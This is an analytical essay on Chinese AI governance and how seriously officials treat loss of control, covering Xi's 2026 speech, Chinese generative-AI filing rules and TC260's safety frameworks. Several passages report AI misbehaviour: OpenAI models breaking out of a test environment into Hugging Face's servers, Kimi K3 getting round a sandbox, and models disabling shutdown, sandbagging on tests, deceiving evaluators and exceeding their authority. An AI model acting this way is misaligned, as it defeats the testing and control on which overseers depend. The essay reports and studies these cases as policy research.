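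Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the same conference and wrote alongside Triolo, was less optimistic. People close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Graylin concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to make progress in Beijing, and that proposals to stop criminals and terrorists from misusing AI had better prospects. Triolo was mostly describing Xi's words and the growing community of safety researchers, while Graylin was describing regulators and companies. A leader's speech may take a year or more to change what regulators check, and it may not change it at all.

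"Human control" may also mean something broader than it does to Western safety researchers. Arcesati points to an essay published in *Qiushi* the day before the speech, which suggests that the Party wants to preserve human judgment and power in a society full of AI. On that view, people could lose control by leaving too many decisions to AI, even if the AI did what it was told.

### How a formula travels

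Most of the language about risk in Xi's speech had been used before. "Always under human control" is nearly word for word from the 2023 Initiative. Li had said much the same in 2025, and so had Ma Zhaoxu, a vice-minister of foreign affairs, at the UN Security Council that September, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* (2025) reports. Monitoring, early warning and emergency response had appeared together in Xi's January speech to the Politburo and, before that, in the government's 2025 guidelines for AI Plus, its programme to spread AI through the economy. Xi's repetition of this language in July is therefore little evidence of new concern.

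Xi's wording spread quickly after 17 July. The state news agency Xinhua published the commentary *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) ("Let AI keep improving human well-being and advancing civilisation") the same day, and *Qiushi*'s website reposted it the next morning. The commentary repeated the four questions and four proposals and discussed each largely in Xi's own words. But where Xi had asked that AI stay "always under human control", it used the older, vaguer formula "safe and controllable" (*anquan kekong*), and it did not use the term *shikong* ("loss of control").

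This is easy to overinterpret. Xi's own proposal on risk has "safe and controllable" in its title, and the commentator also left out the complaint about national security, which nobody in Beijing wanted to hide. Most likely, someone had to shorten the speech in a few hours. Still, the commentator evidently did not consider the new word the main news, although Arcesati and MIRI did.

Other outlets emphasised other parts of the speech. On 20 July state television devoted a whole programme to it (CCTV News, *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity*, 2026). A feature by Xinhua (2026), which a newspaper on the National Bureau of Statistics' website carried two days later, repeated the image of the fast and steady horse and the line about AI as a new engine of growth. By 13 August, the four questions about thinking machines were a rhetorical opening to *China advances global AI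 governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), a long *Global Times* article about industrial success in chips, factories and patents. Its passage on security quotes a Tsinghua University dean on public concern about content and data.

### *Qiushi* on an AI that escaped

On 24 July, *Qiushi*'s website published an article that did more than repeat Xi. It appeared under the byline Zhong Yan and was about the OpenAI incident that Amodei later cited. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"; Zhong, 2026) opens by saying that what humanity had long feared had finally happened. A website article has less authority than a leader's signed text in the printed journal, but *Qiushi*'s editors approved this one and published it in Chinese for Chinese readers.

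Zhong explains that OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had relaxed their safety restrictions to measure their full ability, but had cut them off from the internet. The models broke through that barrier and into Hugging Face's servers to look for material about the test. Zhong compares them to a student who leaves the examination hall to search the teacher's desk for the answers.

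Zhong then explains why a machine without malice would do this, retelling the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up the Earth making them. Zhong argues that making sure everything an AI says is harmless is not enough, because a capable system can combine hundreds or thousands of small steps into a route its designers never imagined. This is close to how Western safety researchers explain the problem, and it is a very different concern from fake videos and rumours. Zhong also quotes Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and reports the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that such fears are exaggerated. Zhong sides with the growing number of people who consider the risk real.

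Zhong disagrees with Amodei about the remedy. People must never refuse to develop and use AI, Zhong writes, and should instead speed up its governance while they develop it. In Zhong's view, Europe regulates too strictly and holds back innovation, while the United States leaves too much to the market and pays too little attention to safety. Zhong cites the escape as proof of the American problem. Zhong says the leading companies should proceed with caution and fit their models with guardrails, and AI agents need clear limits on what they may decide. Zhong ends with Xi's formula, including "always under human control" and the complaint about national security.

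An official outlet could have published a piece like this just to embarrass an American company, so the blame it places on OpenAI is weak evidence of Chinese fears. The explanation of how a system with a harmless goal can do harm is better evidence. Zhong did not need it to criticise OpenAI, and it could make Chinese readers wonder whether Chinese models might do harm in the same way. An equally frank *Qiushi* article about an escape from a Chinese laboratory would be much stronger evidence, because it would embarrass the government's own side.

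### Is it diplomacy?

Much of this was plainly diplomacy. At the 2025 conference Li proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and offered to share China's advances, though Taipei Times (2025) noted that state media did not explain how the organisation would work. Xi promoted it that autumn at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and Ma at the UN. On 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech, 29 countries signed the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) names Russia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan among them. Graylin found no major Western democracy on the list.

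Xi's speech came with aid for developing countries: 5,000 training places over five years, AI centres with six regional groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China called WAICO a bid to compete with the United States over the rules for AI and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese technology. Thome (2026, *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*) and Vaid (2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*) interpreted the event similarly. Graylin agreed about the intent but thought the help would be real, because WAICO's offer closely matches a fund that the UN Secretary-General has proposed.

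All this is strong evidence that China wants influence through AI, but weaker evidence about why Xi mentioned loss of control. WAICO's declared aims are to spread the benefits of AI, narrow the gap between countries and coordinate governance, and Xi's gifts had nothing to do with dangerous models. Loss of control is also not the main concern of the governments China is courting. When the UN held its first global dialogue on AI governance that month, most non-governmental groups that made submissions put safety first, while governments put building their own capacity first. Xi could have left out the *shikong* sentence without losing any signatories. If it was meant to please anyone abroad, it was more likely scientists and Western governments.

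The best argument against the diplomatic reading is that Chinese leaders say similar things at home. The Third Plenum decision is an instruction to the Party. Xi told the Politburo to prepare for technology getting out of control almost six months before he told the world, and he warned Chinese scientists about AI nine days before the conference. The warning to the Politburo was a clause deep inside a speech on industrial policy, which would be an odd way to impress foreigners, even though Xi's Politburo speeches are often published and *Qiushi* published this one on 1 June. Officials noticed the speech. The same day, the industry minister published a *People's Daily* article with almost the same title, *Accelerating Forward-Looking Layout and Development of Future Industries* (Li, 2026).

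These domestic texts make it unlikely that the talk of control is only for show, although the official English version of the July speech suggests that someone adjusted the emphasis for foreign readers. The texts are much less helpful for choosing among the other readings. The January passage discusses risk as part of helping new industries grow, and Xi wanted rules that would keep those industries both lively and well managed. He also told officials to strengthen the Party's centralised leadership before he mentioned technology getting out of control. A leader might start with that instruction out of fear of rogue machines or out of fear mainly for the Party.

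## What the generative AI rules show

A Chinese company must pass a security assessment before it offers a chatbot to the public. The rules are strict, and companies spend money to meet them, but the assessment mostly concerns what a model writes and hardly touches what the model could help someone do or what it might do by itself. This weakens an inference observers often make, that the Chinese state must be cautious about AI because it would hardly burden its own firms in a race with the United States without a good reason.

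### The Interim Measures

The CAC and six other agencies issued the central rules in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, according to the unofficial English translation in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The Measures would therefore not apply to a laboratory that trained a very powerful model and used it only internally, even to build its successor.

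Article 4 requires providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads false information. It also covers discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and accuracy. Under Article 17, providers of any service "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" need a security assessment and must file their algorithms with the authorities.

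That phrase is older than ChatGPT. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a law firm's survey of Chinese AI regulation, finds the same condition in the March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which cover news feeds, short videos and search results. The CAC took a test it had designed for media platforms and applied it to generative AI.

The CAC had published a stricter draft in April 2023. Within three months it gave ground on most of the points that would have been hard for companies to meet:

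| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | No exemption | Exempt if not offered to the public |
| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Services that could sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Accuracy | Content must be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Providers guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
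| Forbidden output | Retrain the model within three months | Correct the model, with no deadline |
| Penalties where other laws are silent | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan, or suspension | Warnings and orders to correct, or suspension |

Some of these changes only removed requirements that no company could have met, such as guaranteeing that a language model's output would always be true. Others, such as the exemption for research, were choices to favour growth. The final rules kept the ban on politically forbidden content.

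### How a company files

Filing is the registration and security assessment that Article 17 requires. The practical instructions come from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), followed it and took effect in November 2025 with nearly all the same numbers. For a new chatbot, the process looks like this:

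1. The company checks its training data. It samples each source and rejects any in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy". Staff then read at least 4,000 random items from the whole collection, of which 96% must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the collection, and there the figure is 98%.
2. It prepares its test materials: a library of at least 10,000 keywords, a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and 500 that it should not refuse. It updates the keywords weekly and the test questions monthly.
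3. It puts at least 1,000 of the test questions to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
4. It tries at least 300 questions from each of the other two banks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first kind and no more than 5% of the second.
5. It writes a report that marks every requirement as met, not met or not applicable. If the company did the assessment itself, its legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the manager responsible for its legality all sign.
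6. It applies through the local cyberspace office, and the CAC in Beijing completes the filing. The company must then display the model's name and filing number to users.

The bank of questions that a model should not refuse covers China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects. Without it, a company could pass by having its chatbot refuse all political questions. The regulator evidently wants models to discuss these subjects and give answers the Party considers correct.

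A company that only builds an app on someone else's filed model just has to register the app with the local office.

It is a little unclear how binding the numbers are. The Measures are binding, but Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance consultancy, lists the 2025 standard as "recommended". The standard's main text keeps the 90% pass rate but moves the question banks and refusal rates to an appendix "for reference". Georgetown's CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its more stringent measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. But the standard's introduction says that it supports filing, so a company that wants a filing number has a strong reason to follow it.

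Filing has not become a bottleneck. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals at the end of 2025, and the CAC has announced new ones every two months since:

| Period | Services filed | Apps registered |
|---|---|---|
| Total at the end of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 |
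| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 |
| Total on 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first two rows for 2026 come from two Digital Policy Alert entries, *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and the one for the following period. The July–August row comes from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the last two from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The May–June figures are the totals minus the figures for the other periods.

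Companies filed 497 services in ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. But the announcements include only successful filings, so they don't show how many applicants failed, how long the rest waited, or which models companies never submitted because they expected trouble.

### What the tests look for

The 31 risks are the best guide to what the regulator fears, because they determine what companies test. Both versions of the requirements contain the same list:

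| Group | Number of risks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Undermining national unity |
| Discrimination | 9 | Discrimination by region of origin |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Exposing personal information |
| Failings in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content |

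The standard presents all 31 as risks of training data and generated content, though two or three, such as unfair competition, are about how a company behaves. None is a dangerous capability, but a few could be interpreted to cover one. For example, a recipe for nerve gas might count as content that endangers another person's health, or as content that some other law prohibits. The ban on promoting terrorism applies to propaganda, however, so it would not cover a model's explanation of how to culture a pathogen unless the explanation also promoted terrorism.

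The question banks have the same emphasis. A company must write at least 50 test questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. That makes 850 questions about political content and discrimination, and 280 about everything else. The company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870 or so in a bank of about 2,000.

The 90% pass rate also makes sense only for content. If one chatbot answer in ten insults a revolutionary hero, the company can filter it or apologise, but a model that gave working instructions for a biological weapon one time in ten would fail any reasonable test.

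The 2024 document did include one sentence on such dangers, in its general provisions. Under it, providers were to watch the long-term risks of AI, be cautious about systems that might deceive humans, copy themselves or modify themselves, and pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons. Some of the drafters clearly knew the Western literature. But the assessment covers only chapters 5 to 8, and this sentence is in chapter 4, so no company had to report a result for it. The 2025 standard leaves the sentence out rather than turning it into a test. By then TC260 had a separate, voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework in which to discuss the concern, so the omission doesn't show that the concern had vanished.

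Alex Colville's critique of Chinese "safety" for the China Media Project is mainly about this list. Colville looked at sample questions that one of the main drafting bodies had helped to write. According to these questions, advocating human rights can threaten state power, Taiwan's democratisation undermines national unity, and academic research or public art can be a form of terrorism. Colville then asked Chinese chatbots, in English, about programmes to preserve Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work instead, while Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, along with government-sponsored ones. Zhipu's model also denied that Taiwan had gone through any "democratization process".

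The three chatbots' answers are what one would expect from the standard, though a handful of questions is a small sample. Colville also put a question to DeepSeek's model through an outside provider, where the filters in the company's own app would not apply, and still got the stock answer. That answer therefore probably came from the model's training.

Another of Colville's arguments is weaker. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 safety pledge also contributed to the standard, and Colville takes this as a sign that the pledge uses "safety" in the same political sense. But China's largest AI companies would be involved in both whatever they believed. A company can train its chatbot to give the official position on Taiwan because the law requires it, and also worry about losing control of a future model.

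Some lists of catastrophic AI risks include authoritarian governments using AI to shape public opinion. Colville also makes the point, which Western safety researchers sometimes miss, that by this definition the filing system is itself part of the danger and a stricter version would make things worse.

### Labels, companions and agents

Since 2023 Chinese regulators have added rules on particular products and harms. A mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. According to Tech Jacks Solutions' summary, it specifies visible labels, hidden metadata and watermarks. The CAC enforces labelling. The February 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, lists a crackdown that month on false information without AI labels. The January issue lists an appeal hearing in China's first case of an AI provider sentenced over pornography.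 The crackdown and the court case both concern content, as does Chen Yixin's worry about a fake video of a leader.

In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies finalized their rules on AI companions, which took effect on 15 July. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (AI Safety in China, 2026) compares them with the December 2025 draft. The agencies again relaxed the requirements that companies would have found hardest to meet. The rules now cover only services that offer continuous emotional interaction, instead of every human-like AI service. They also no longer require a person to take over a conversation in an emergency, such as when a user talks about suicide. Companies need only take "necessary intervention measures" and reach a guardian or emergency contact.

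However, the agencies made the rules stricter for children. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or family members, and they need a parent's consent for users under 14. So the state does not always give way to business, even on a popular product that makes money. It set these limits because it cared about the children, or about how their parents would react.

Another rule finished that April is an exception to the exemption for research. The industry ministry and nine other bodies now require universities, research institutes and companies to set up AI ethics committees to review projects before they begin. Certain high-risk projects also need a review by outside experts. The draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", a phrase the final version dropped. A committee could in principle stop a dangerous experiment before anyone had trained a model, but much will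 depend on supporting standards that CAICT and another institute have yet to write, and an institution may pay an outside service centre to do the review.

The rules closest to Western concerns are the guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other agencies issued in May 2026. Agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper behaviour. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data and software vulnerabilities, and give users the final decision about an agent's autonomous actions.

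An agent that deletes a company's files or breaks into another company's servers has gone out of control in an operational sense, and the guidelines would be useful against both. They are still weaker evidence than the Interim Measures, because Chinese guidelines usually carry no penalties of their own, and "improve your ability to intervene" is too vague a standard for a company to clearly fail. TC260 has proposed eight standards on agents, six of them for the next year or two, which may provide clearer tests.

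### Does strict regulation mean caution?

The rules are some evidence of caution. A company that skips the assessment risks an order to suspend its service. Compliance takes staff, data and time, and managers have to sign for the results, all before launch, when delay hurts most. The Chinese government is therefore willing to delay a product for the sake of something it cares about, which counts against the crudest view that it puts growth ahead of everything else.

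But a government that cared only about political content would also want a filing system, so the evidence about catastrophic risk lies in the details of the rules, which suggest a concern with speech and social order. A company has to file for a mediocre chatbot with a million users, because it could influence opinion, but not for a far more capable model that only 200 engineers can use. A regulator worried about loss of control would have been at least as interested in the more capable model.

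The Measures do regulate training, although critics of the inference sometimes claim otherwise. Article 7 requires lawful sources and better training data, the filing tests cover that data, and under the national standard companies are to treat the safety of a model's output as one of the main measures of success during training. Chinese rules affect the content a model learns to produce, but they do not limit how capable it may become or require a company to stop at any point in training to check for dangerous abilities.

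The history of the drafts is more ambiguous. Regulators eased both the Interim Measures and the companion rules before finalizing them, which fits the growth-first reading. But Western governments also weaken drafts after companies complain, and a regulator may drop an unworkable rule without caring any less about the harm.

The same filing system could be used to check for dangerous capabilities, which is a good reason to still find it reassuring. China already has a checkpoint before release, officials who run it, companies that are used to it and a list of risks that TC260 can revise. Article 19 already requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors. Adding "gives substantial help in making a biological weapon" as a 32nd risk would take one line, while a country without a filing system would have to pass a law first. The CAC has also been quick to extend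 filing to new products. The services filed in September and October included three that run on phones and one AI companion.

Adding a line to the rules would not be enough, however. Testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon requires biologists, and a test for deception has to account for a model that behaves well because it has noticed the test. The check also comes too late for some dangers. Reuters reports that in August 2026 Moonshot's model Kimi K3 got round a sandbox, a closed testing environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute. A model that can do that may cause harm while its developers are still testing it, before they apply for filing.

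Another gap concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. According to AI Safety in China, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, two legal scholars at Tongji University, argue that China lacks adequate means to assess the risks of these models or track their spread. They propose a permanent assessment centre but see no urgent need to regulate the models yet.

China's ability to adapt the system is therefore evidence about how fast it could act if its leaders became alarmed, but weak evidence about whether they are alarmed now.

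### What a rule against catastrophe would look like

A rule aimed at catastrophic risk would apply to a model because of its capabilities or the computing power used to train it, even if few people used it. It would also cover use inside the company. Companies would have to test whether a model can help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and whether it can deceive people, copy itself or resist shutdown. The rule would set a test result at which the company had to stop training or withhold the model, and it would give an agency the power to enforce this. Companies would also have to report escapes and near misses.

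None of the rules above fits this description. The ethics reviews cover research but set no fixed thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The agent guidelines mention loss of control, but they treat it at the product level. Regulators may give companies instructions that outsiders never see. As in the invented example, the lack of such a rule should only slightly lower one's estimate of official concern.

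A general AI law would be the obvious place for one. China still had no such law in early November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), but official language about it had become firmer. At the annual legislative session in March, the justice minister promised faster research into AI legislation. On 31 July, two weeks after Xi's speech, a spokesman for the planning commission promised to speed up the law itself and repeated Xi's image of the horse that runs both fast and steadily (TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026)). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, another commission official, said it would speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" law and create safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, which, taken literally, includes training.

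Nobody has published an official draft of a unified law. AI Safety in China reports that two state media articles in April argued that conditions were "not ripe" for one and that it would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology. It may also matter that the promises come from the planning commission, whose main interest is growth.

Legal scholars have written several drafts of their own, and some now discuss extreme risks. In early 2026, according to AI Safety in China, a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences outlined changes to its model law that would make developers monitor, assess and prevent catastrophes arising from loss of control. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law called for emergency procedures and for accountability when extreme risks materialise. A shorter draft from Nanjing University would ban uses such as terrorism and the manipulation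 of minors. Its high-risk category includes systems capable of "social mobilization", which has long concerned the CAC.

These are proposals by professors, and the government may ignore them. If an official draft appears, its scope will be more informative than its preamble, which will almost certainly include a promise to keep AI under human control. It will matter most whether the draft applies to powerful models before anyone has offered them to the public.

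## What safety frameworks and standards say about loss of control

Chinese officials and experts discuss catastrophic risk much more openly in voluntary documents than in binding rules. The most important is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. Each version includes a passage on loss of control, which no company has to act on. In two years, that passage has gone from treating loss of control as a remote possibility to describing things models have already done.

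### Three versions of one passage

In version 1.0, as Reuters summarises it, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out future AI obtaining outside resources on its own, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and then perhaps competing with people for control. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) describes the same scenario as AI "attempting to seize control from humans". The scenario is frightening, but saying that it cannot be ruled out is about the weakest way to acknowledge a risk.

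Version 2.0 of the Framework added a scenario for how loss of control might start, in which AI makes a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, then gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power. TC260 also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of the Framework's governing principles. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (James Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says the Framework called for more consensus on tackling the problem together. A new appendix said that people should keep the final decision at critical stages, and the Framework suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. China Daily reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, called the shift towards keeping AI under human control a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website. Wang listed humanity's long-term survival among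 the things the Framework was meant to protect.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), issued under the guidance of China's internet regulator, no longer treats loss of control as purely a future danger. Its preface says that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can foresee and control. Recursive self-improvement is also Amodei's main worry.

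The list of risks also covers how current models behave. To complete a task, a model may take permissions and resources that nobody gave it, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A box cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown procedure, did worse on purpose when they detected that they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour raises doubts about whether people can control and interrupt AI or trust safety tests. It separately says that agents with legitimate goals might attack computer networks on their own initiative.

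| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people might lose control | AI gains resources, copies itself and seeks power | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Self-improvement outruns people's foresight; models evade shutdown and deceive testers |
| When | In the future | In the future | Partly now |
| A governing principle on loss of control | No | Yes | Yes, with misbehaving agents as the example |

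The box in version 3.0 is better evidence of concern than the *Qiushi* article on the OpenAI incident. The article let Chinese readers treat the escape as an American failure. In the box, TC260 names no company or country and presents such behaviour as a flaw of AI models in general, which would include Chinese ones.

Other parts of version 3.0 are weaker evidence because they repeat Xi's speech of July 2026. The preface refers to Xi's four questions. The principle on loss of control now includes his list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, along with the phrase "always under human control". TC260 could hardly have left these out. But Xi did not mention self-improving AI or models that deceive their testers in that speech, so the drafters chose to add those.

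Version 3.0 also calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (*diyi yaowu*), and makes preventing risk the "starting point" and goal of governance. The English text in AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024) already puts innovation first, so this wording does not seem to be a retreat from the warnings in the preface. The same paragraph of version 3.0 includes a commitment to study shared norms for dealing with AI's "catastrophic risks". All three versions acknowledge the risk of loss of control, but none ranks preventing it above developing AI.

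Searching these documents for "loss of control" is a poor way to measure concern. In version 2.0, "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" refers to terrorists learning from AI how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, which is misuse. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of the term in the Chinese literature on AI. It distinguishes two ordinary meanings: a machine stops following rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to manage it. An agent that deletes the wrong files fits the first meaning, but only the second comes close to the disaster Amodei fears.

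### Who writes the Framework, and what follows from it

Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says version 3.0 is not mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. A company that ignores the passage on loss of control therefore breaks no rule.

Officials and experts drafted the framework together. TC260 brought in the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's data and technology centre, research institutes and companies for version 3.0, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Version 2.0 credited many of the country's leading AI policy specialists, as well as Alibaba and Huawei. Because the CAC guided the work, the framework is better evidence of the regulator's thinking than a professor's article, but weaker evidence than a rule.

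The CAC may also have institutional reasons to keep publishing. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the agency has been slow to issue new binding rules on AI and maintains its influence through yearly updates to the framework. If so, it needs new material each September, and the latest frightening test results would provide it. This would explain why a new version appears every year, but it would not explain as well why the drafters put self-improvement in the preface when they had plenty of safer material about agents and robots.

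The most detailed Western reading of version 2.0 is by Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. They compare it to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk framework, but expect China to turn its document into standards and regulation much faster. The process had already begun with version 1.0:

1. In September 2024, TC260 published the Framework, which paired each risk with technical countermeasures.
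2. Four months later, it released a draft plan of the standards needed to put the Framework into practice.
3. Over the following nine months, the authorities finalised some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, and put them into effect.

Version 2.0 led to a similar step. It introduced a system for grading risks by how intelligent an AI system is, what it is used for and how widely it is used. Ten days later TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading. Intelligence is the most important factor here because China's filing system largely leaves out powerful models with few users, while a standard that counts intelligence could in principle put such a model in a high category. Having few users could still lower the model's grade, so the effect will depend on how the standard weighs the three factors.

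CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) says version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework places more emphasis on grading and on matching the strictness of measures to the level of risk. Under the framework, government departments are to improve rules, standards and monitoring, and companies are to build safety into every stage of a product's life, from design to withdrawal. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, one of the drafting bodies, described a testing system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. If regulators applied those checks to deception or resistance to shutdown, they would be putting resources into reducing the risk of loss of control.

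So far there is little sign of this. The first standards to come out of the Framework were about labels, and the national standard left out the one sentence on self-copying systems in the 2024 filing requirements. In the CNR report, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre said regular testing was lacking for poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails. Neither that report nor the official notice of the release mentions loss of control, although both promise "controllable" AI. A TC260 standard with a test for deception or shutdown resistance that a model can fail would be stronger evidence of concern.

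Sheehan and Singer also concluded that the Framework was written mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, rather than for foreigners. TC260 did publish an English translation with each of the first two versions, and wrote version 1.0 partly to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. But the Framework had already led to Chinese standards, and TC260 released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before the UN General Assembly, where China presented something else. TC260 launched version 3.0 at the same annual event, in Jinan, and again included an English text.

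Sheehan and Singer could not tell how the Party ranks the nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. Control of political content had driven the binding rules until then, and they did not expect that to change. They judged that China still gave more weight to AI's opportunities than to its risks, "in both rhetoric and practice", though the new technical detail might be adding substance to talk of safety that had been largely symbolic. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* similarly said in May 2026 that AI safety had risen much higher on the Chinese government's agenda, but that the government had not made up its mind about it.

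### A medium-low priority

A November 2025 report by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, gave loss of control over AGI "medium-low" priority, the third of four levels, according to AI Safety in China. The top level covers severe and likely harms that current systems already cause, and examples at the bottom level include uses of AI that are still at the proof-of-concept stage. CAICT's testing followed the same priorities. It assessed 15 open-weight coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, mainly for faulty code and help with cyberattacks, and rated two of them high-risk.

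CAICT's ranking is the best evidence against the view that the Framework's warnings reflect a high priority. The Framework provides no such ranking, and CAICT wrote its own for a Chinese audience, with no obvious reason to play the danger down. However, CAICT belongs to a different part of the bureaucracy from TC260, and its ministry's job is to promote industry.

The ranking also depends heavily on CAICT's method, which scores likelihood and technological maturity separately. Loss of control over AGI is unlikely soon largely because the technology is immature, so the method counts much the same factor twice. The likelihoods are also guesses. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), which CAICT published two months later, says that the probability of events such as the use of AI for biological or chemical weapons is hard to calculate, and urges readers to admit how limited their understanding of AI safety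 is.

That report discusses models that resist shutdown, deceive their testers and behave better when they are being tested, but it also says that global attention has moved from broad risks to practical ones that hold back industry. Its examples include France renaming the AI Safety Summit the AI Action Summit, and Britain renaming its AI Safety Institute. CAICT evidently thought that Western governments had made the same shift. A low priority for loss of control in China in early 2026 is therefore weak evidence of a gap between China and the West.

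By October 2026 the tone had changed. Hu Naying, deputy head of safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, wrote in Xinhua's *AI越界警示* (2026) that recent incidents showed safety measures falling behind AI's capabilities, though they did not prove that AI was generally out of control, let alone conscious. In its own tests, CAICT found that some frontier models, under certain conditions, exceeded their authority and attacked real systems. Hu wanted China to move from reacting to problems to "active defence" while the risk was still small in scale. This would include independent tests of highly autonomous models before release and clear responsibility for dangerous training and testing.

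Hu reports that some of the behaviour that makes loss of control plausible has now appeared in CAICT's own tests, which removes part of the reason for the old ranking. But Hu does not give a new ranking, and the article is mostly about agents that overstep their instructions rather than AGI. Hu also admits that China's methods for evaluating dangerous autonomous abilities still need work, which may help to explain why TC260 has no standard for them.

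### AI in the emergency plan

China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan puts AI *anquan* incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics, according to the LessWrong post *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. The post takes this as a sign that Chinese officials think AI could plausibly cause mass casualties soon.

AI's inclusion in the plan is little evidence of when officials expect an AI disaster, because governments also plan for disasters they think are rare. The word *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, also leaves open what kind of incident they had in mind. A failure of the AI running a power grid would count, and so might a flood of fake videos during a riot. Still, Chinese officials have to prepare for what is in the plan, so it is better evidence than a speech at a summit. It shows that the government acknowledges that AI could cause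 a national emergency and is prepared to spend some effort planning for one.

In September 2025 TC260 followed with a guide to responding to AI emergencies. Concordia AI notes that the guide does not explicitly address frontier risks, which makes it less encouraging for anyone worried about loss of control.

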